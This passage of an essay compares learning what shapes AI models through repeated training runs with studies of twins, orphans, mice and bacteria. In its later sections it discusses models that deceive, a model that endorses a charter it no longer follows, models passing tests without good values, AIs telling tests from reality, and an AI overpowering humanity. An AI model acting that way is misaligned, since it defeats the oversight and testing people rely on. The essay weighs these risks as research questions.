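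SmolLM3 ran into a different problem of scale. The team restarted the main run after a trillion tokens because the model was doing worse than expected. Hugging Face explains that the software had split each layer's weights between chips, and a bug gave every chip the same seed, so the pieces started with matching random numbers instead of independent ones. Repeated runs of a model small enough to fit on one chip would not have revealed this bug.

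Effects on an assistant's conduct have grown with model size in some comparisons and shrunk in others. Midtraining on a charter had a larger effect on Baines and colleagues' largest model than on a smaller one, at least for rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Stories about AIs, however, had less effect on OpenAI's reasoning model than on Tice and colleagues' smaller models. Neither pattern is well established, because nearly all of these comparisons had one run per condition, and OpenAI's model was also trained differently from Tice and colleagues' models.

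We know least about whether small models' run-to-run variation predicts that of large ones. Evidence from the PolyPythias and from Madaan and colleagues' models is mixed on whether larger models vary less. A developer who trains one frontier model and estimates its standard deviation from small ones could therefore guess too high or too low. I would trust small runs for choosing between two data sets on average score, but not for estimating how often a frontier recipe produces a model that deceives people.

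### When AI systems choose the experiments

AI systems can now reduce the cost of answering a research question. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt ended after 40 H100-hours of computing or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the same problems, at least two per problem.

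The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the experimental computing. An attempt by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert attempt. Frontier models' efficiency in using experimental computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no similar acceleration.

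At $2.20 per H100-hour, an experiment that took an expert 40 H100-hours would cost $88, and one 2.3 times as efficient would cost about $38. This makes it cheaper to find out which small experiments are worth running. But 40 H100-hours is only about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and a frontier run takes about two million times as many.

Better experimental design can also reduce the number of runs needed, for example by pairing runs that share a seed or by using a less noisy test. But however well an AI system plans ten full-size runs, it still needs enough compute for all ten.

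## Comparison with the study of human and animal upbringing

People often compare training an AI with raising a child. Researchers can re-run a model's training but not a child's upbringing, so how far the comparison holds depends partly on how much they can learn about an upbringing without re-runs, and how much more they can learn about a model with them.

### Twins and adopted children

Identical twins are the closest human counterpart to repeat runs. They start with nearly the same genes, and Scientific American's *Becoming an individual twin isn't about genetics or environment* notes that most of them grow up together and go to the same school. If one twin is anxious and the other isn't, the cause is probably something they didn't share, such as an illness, a friend or chance differences in how their brains grew.

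Researchers usually compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose a trait has a correlation of $r_I$ between identical twins and $r_F$ between fraternal twins. The simplest method then divides the variation in the trait into three parts:

$$\text{genes} = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad \text{shared home} = 2r_F - r_I, \qquad \text{the rest} = 1 - r_I$$

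If the correlation for a trait were 0.75 between identical twins and 0.45 between fraternal twins, genes would account for 60% of the variation, the shared home for 15% and everything else for 25%. That last part corresponds to run-to-run variation, although it also includes measurement error.

The twin method assumes, among other things, that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. It also accounts only for differences that already exist among the people studied. If every family in a study feeds its children well, diet will seem to have no effect on height, although hunger would stunt any of the children. A data ablation, by contrast, can test a change in training that no existing model has had.

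Adoption separates the parents who gave a child its genes from the parents who raise it. It can also be a natural experiment, as when British families adopted children from Romanian orphanages after the communist government fell. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) describes a study that followed 165 of these children, who had spent up to 42 months in an institution, and 52 adopted children who had not lived in one. Some of the Romanian children had lasting problems, including severe cognitive impairment and behaviour resembling autism. Almost all of the children with these problems were adopted after the age of six months.

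But the children who left early were not chosen at random, so they may have been healthier to begin with. A more recent result from this group has the same problem. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) reports that symptoms improved more in children who received psychological therapy or special educational support, even after the analysis adjusted for the length of the deprivation. But the families who obtained this help may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

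### Accidents and a harmful experiment

Some of the best-known evidence comes from children whom adults had cut off from language. In 1970, a welfare agency in the United States took custody of a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, who had lived strapped to a chair. After four years of help with language, she used it about as well as a two-year-old. Another girl, known as Isabelle, had spent six and a half years shut in a room with a mother who could neither hear nor speak. Within 18 months of starting lessons, she knew an estimated 1,500 to 2,500 words and could form complex sentences.

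The contrast between Isabelle and Genie fits the idea that young children learn a first language much more easily than older ones. But Isabelle had company, while Genie had very little and was malnourished, and nobody knows how either girl would have developed in an ordinary home. Comparing them is like comparing two models that differ in seed, data and design, each trained only once.

Deliberate experiments can control more, but some have harmed children. In 1939, Mary Tudor, a graduate student at the University of Iowa, ran what is now called the Monster Study on 22 orphans aged 5 to 15. Her supervisor, Wendell Johnson, suspected that children begin to stutter because adults label them as stutterers. Ten of the orphans already stuttered. Tudor told five of them that their speech was fine and the other five that it was as bad as people said. Of the twelve who spoke normally, she praised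 six and told the other six that they were beginning to stutter and must not speak unless they could do it right. The children and the orphanage staff thought the sessions were speech therapy.

The six fluent children whom Tudor criticised became hesitant and reluctant to talk, and their schoolwork suffered, but they did not stutter notably more. The formula for sample size suggests that two groups of six can reliably show only a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, so the experiment was poor evidence either for or against Johnson's theory. Tudor returned three times to try to repair the harm, with limited success, and some of the children had speech problems for the rest of their lives. A researcher who did the same to a model could undo the harm by reloading its earlier weights.

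### A randomised trial of foster care

Human upbringing can sometimes be studied by experiment. In 2001, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began to compare foster care with life in Romanian institutions by assigning young children to one or the other at random. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team screened 187 children and excluded 51 for medical reasons. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the investigators then drew the names of the remaining 136 from a hat. Half went to foster families that the project trained, paid and supported, and half stayed in institutional care.

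Foster care had only recently become legal in Romania and few children could get it, so the project gave half the children an option that had hardly existed before. Ethics committees in Romania and at the investigators' own institutions approved the trial, but they would presumably not have approved taking children out of families to see how an orphanage affected them. A trial with children can only add something that might help them, whereas researchers can also train a model on data that might make it behave worse, such as stories about badly behaved AIs.

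The effect of foster care varied by trait. Humphreys, King and colleagues found in *Foster Care Leads to Sustained Cognitive Gains Following Severe Early Deprivation* that, at 18, young people assigned to foster care had IQs 9 points higher on average than those assigned to institutions. That is 0.6 standard deviations, a little more than the smallest difference that a comparison of two groups of 68 can reliably detect. The project did not interfere with later moves between institutions and families, so the figure measures the effect of the original random assignment and may understate the benefit of family life. Foster care had little effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or on most measures of planning and self-control.

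Mens and colleagues expected better heart and metabolic health at age 22 in the foster-care group, but found a higher average body mass index (p = 0.03) and larger waists. With about a dozen measures, one such difference could easily arise by chance. But earlier follow-ups had also found faster weight gain in this group, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The trial is weaker evidence about timing, because random assignment determined whether a child went to a family but not at what age. Nelson and colleagues report that children placed with families by the age of two had higher IQs at four and a half than those placed later. The cut-off was about 15 months for language and 12 months for physical growth. But children placed earlier had also spent less time in an institution, so it is hard to separate the effect of age from the effect of longer deprivation. The IQ gap between early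 and late placements had also disappeared by the age of eight. With a model, a researcher could hold the amount of bad data fixed and vary only when it appears in training.

Randomisation makes two groups of children alike on average, but each child is in only one group, so researchers can't tell what foster care did for any one child. With AI models, they can fork a training run and compare the two branches to see what a change did to one particular model.

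Researchers have used animals to study the effects of harmful experiences. Nelson and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed the mothers of infant rhesus monkeys when the infants were one week, one month or three months old. The earlier the loss, the more disturbed the infants' behaviour, and many of the abnormalities lasted into adulthood. Like proxy runs in AI research, such studies allow changes that would be impossible in the real case, but researchers still have to show that the results carry over.

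### Identical mice that grow apart

Laboratory mice from an inbred strain are almost genetically identical, so a group of them resembles a set of repeat runs. In a 2013 experiment that Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reproduces with notes, Freund and colleagues put 40 young female mice in one large enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas tracked its movements. The researchers measured how evenly each mouse used the space by its roaming entropy:

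$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time the mouse spent near antenna $i$. The value is zero for a mouse that never leaves one spot and highest for one that divides its time equally among all 20 antennas.

Freund and colleagues added up each mouse's roaming over four periods, and the variance of this running total between mice grew 22-fold from the first period to the last. This overstates how much the mice diverged. If every mouse had roamed as much in each later period as in the first, the differences between the totals would have quadrupled, and the variance would still have grown 16-fold. A 22-fold increase requires the standard deviation of roaming in the later periods to be at least 23% larger on average than in the first. A mouse's early roaming did not significantly predict how its roaming changed afterwards (p = 0.07), which is better evidence that new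 differences emerged, although a weak link is still possible.

Mice that roamed more widely tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory (r = 0.46). Roaming therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons, but the correlation doesn't show whether either caused the other.

Researchers cannot control the chance factors in a mouse's development that correspond to a training seed, or say exactly what they are. Freund and colleagues suggest a few remaining genetic differences, random variation in gene activity and small differences in early life. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) supports the last of these, because ordinary differences in mothers' behaviour were associated with differences in behaviour and new neurons among genetically identical pups.

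The 40 mice lived together and could affect one another, so they were not independent runs either. In some ways, one enclosure is a single run with 40 interacting parts, and Freund and colleagues expected each new group to form a slightly different society. Later groups have shown similar effects. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in such an enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found greater variability in some traits but not others. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) again found growing differences in roaming, among 38 mice.

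### Bacteria restarted from frozen samples

Biologists come closest to checkpoints and forked runs with bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, and his laboratory has been freezing samples from them ever since. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose in a liquid that also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes how one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,000 generations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that it was still the only one after 30 years. One population in 12 is compatible with anywhere from 0.2% to 38% of such populations evolving the ability in that time.

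National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* sets out two likely explanations. The ability might need one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might depend on earlier changes in that population. To find out which, Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, thawed samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again in three separate sets of replays.

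According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Discover Magazine's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, the trait did not appear among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve it, so the researchers concluded that some enabling mutation had occurred by generation 20,000. The comparison with later samples is essential because finding no cases among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells shows only that the rate was probably below one in 2.8 trillion, which a very rare mutation could also explain.

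In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question how much the experiment shows about dependence on history. Their group had earlier obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* within about 100 generations by growing the bacteria in conditions that strongly favoured the trait. The replay results may still hold for Lenski's conditions, but a trait that depends on history in one environment may arise easily in another. The same caution applies to Pawlak's image classifiers, because most of the lasting harm from early blurring disappeared when he reset the learning rate.

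The experiments with bacteria show how to test for path dependence, but they follow evolving lineages, not individuals growing up. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018), a review of many such experiments, tentatively concludes that closely related founders often evolve in the same way and that outcomes differ more as histories diverge.

### The argument from repeatability

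These methods let researchers state more exactly what is special about models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can re-run a person's development with one thing changed.
2. Researchers can re-run a model's development that way.
3. The runs they can afford tell them about the models that matter most.
4. Comparisons with child-rearing therefore understate how well people can learn what shapes an AI.

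Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, writes that after each experiment "you can always restore an AI to its exact original state", and he expects research on controlling AIs to advance much faster than research on controlling people. His expectation about control goes further than the conclusion above, which is only about identifying causes.

The claim about people is true of individuals, but a randomised trial can answer questions about averages in much the same way as repeat runs, as the Bucharest project did for IQ.

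The claim about models is true of small ones, which researchers have retrained bit for bit. But restoring a model only means loading a saved checkpoint, which doesn't show why the model developed as it did. Pope also says that even the largest models cost a fraction as much as human subjects. This is true of questioning a finished model, but pretraining a frontier model again costs roughly as much as a large hospital.

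In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) objects that future AIs may not stay fixed between experiments. He expects them to resemble brains and to keep changing their own weights as they think and work. Even reading a newspaper would make such an AI slightly different from the one researchers tested. Nora Belrose has answered that researchers can include this learning in the experiment by letting copies of the AI learn in different environments and observing the results.

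Researchers can re-run an AI's learning in a laboratory, where they can save a copy before the learning starts. This works less well for an AI that has spent a year among people. If developers recorded everything it saw and replayed the record to a copy with one thing changed, the copy would soon act differently. The people it dealt with would have responded differently to those actions, so the rest of the record would no longer fit. To that extent, re-running such an AI's development would be as hard as re-running a person's.

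### Do the affordable runs tell us about the models that matter?

The most disputed premise is that evidence from today's models will apply to future ones. Byrnes argues that if the most powerful future AIs work differently from today's language models, evidence from language models is worthless for predicting how they will behave. He grants that many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic claims would seem plausible for AIs trained much as current models are, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too. "Worthless" is probably too strong for experimental methods, since repeat runs and ablations could be used on any system that people train and can copy. It may well be right about particular findings, such as which stage of training matters most.

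Even if future AIs are language models, most of the runs that researchers can afford are of small models, which predict a large model's average scores better than its behavior. Researchers who study children have an advantage that the argument leaves out, because they can directly study the kind of subject they want to understand, as the Bucharest team did when it compared 68 children with 68 others. Nobody outside the companies that train frontier models has seen even two pretraining runs of the same model that differ only in the seed.

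Researchers can already learn about causes in small models, and in the later stages of training large ones, in ways that child psychologists cannot. But there is less evidence about the effects of chance in pretraining a frontier model than about many effects of human upbringing.

### What each kind of learner brings to its upbringing

The comparison with children can also mislead for reasons unrelated to repetition. Byrnes thinks people become kind mostly because evolution gave them drives toward kindness, and only slightly because parents reward it. He makes an exception for extreme treatment, such as malnutrition or isolation from all human contact. The cases of Genie and the Romanian orphanages fall within that exception, so they show that severe deprivation does harm but not how much ordinary parenting matters.

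In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a web page that accompanies their book on the danger of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that neither babies nor AIs are blank slates. They say that a child's response to kindness or a lecture depends on how human brains work, and that an AI treated the same way would respond differently.

If anything, this is a reason to run the experiment instead of guessing from how children develop, not a reason to doubt that researchers can find out what training does to a model. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a model trained to imitate people can display a trait without having it, just as an AI that imitates a drunk doesn't become drunk. This limits what repeated runs can reveal. Baines and colleagues could see that their model endorsed a charter it no longer followed because they had tests of both its words and its choices. If a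 model behaved well on every available test for some reason other than good values, the models from a hundred repeat runs might all pass too.

### Knowing a cause and correcting it

Knowing what caused a trait doesn't always provide a way to change it. Yang and Park couldn't rescue a poor pretraining run by fine-tuning it again, and Jose and Stastny's documents did not remove the association they targeted. Psychologists often face the same problem. They may be confident that early deprivation harmed a teenager but unable to repair the damage.

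A remedy can work even when the cause isn't understood. Foster care raised IQ, although the trial couldn't show which part of family life was responsible, and reinforcement learning improved the conduct of OpenAI's models whatever had caused their earlier faults. Unlike parents, developers can also return to a checkpoint from before the cause and train again without it. They need to have kept the checkpoint and be able to pay for the new training, and the change may create new problems.

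### Failures that nobody can undo

Researchers can reload a model that has sabotaged a test, but reloading a model that has sabotaged a real power grid doesn't restore the power. Soares makes the most serious version of this objection in *quick takes on ai is easy to control*. He accepts that people could work out how to align AI given enough time and experiments, but he worries that the first AI able to overpower humanity will also be the first real test of their theories about such AIs. Scientists usually learn from seeing a first theory fail, and even Newton's mechanics, after much successful testing, failed at high energies. Soares argues that nobody would get a second attempt if the theories about such an AI failed.

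In his view, simulated tests have limited use because a capable AI could find ways to tell them from real situations. Repeat runs don't solve this problem, because they can reveal a failure only if the test includes its trigger. If that trigger is a real chance to take power, a safe experiment can't include it.

In his reply, Pope accuses Soares of misreading the essay and rejects comparisons between training and evolution. He also argues that human values are easy for AIs to learn and act on, so an AI would become aligned before it became able to destroy civilisation. Repeated training can provide some evidence by showing how early and how reliably models of increasing ability come to behave well. But Pope's prediction is about AIs far more capable than any that researchers could safely train repeatedly, so Soares's objection remains.

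### What is left of the comparison with raising a child

Researchers can repeat an AI's training, which weakens arguments based on how little we can know about a child's upbringing, such as the argument that if nobody can tell why one child in a family became cruel, nobody will be able to tell why an AI became deceptive. Researchers can retrain smaller versions of the AI without the suspected data and count how many still deceive. The argument keeps some force for a frontier model whose bad trait may come from chance in pretraining.

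Repeated training runs support the warning that a good upbringing doesn't guarantee a good character. For example, 25 versions of BERT trained on the same data with the same method ranged from almost no measured gender bias to a great deal. Repeated runs also don't rule out the related concern that a child who behaves well at home may behave differently as an adult with power, because they don't show how a model behaves in circumstances that none of the tests included.

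Researchers can use repeated training runs to test the hope, drawn from human upbringing, that an AI raised with kindness will turn out kind. Results from training on stories about well-behaved AIs are mixed so far, but they don't depend on how children respond to kindness.

Because training can be repeated, developers have less excuse than parents for failing to foresee a bad outcome. A parent whose child turns out badly can fairly say that they could not try the upbringing first. A developer who could afford only one full-sized run can say the same about that run, but not about a flaw that ten cheap runs would have revealed.
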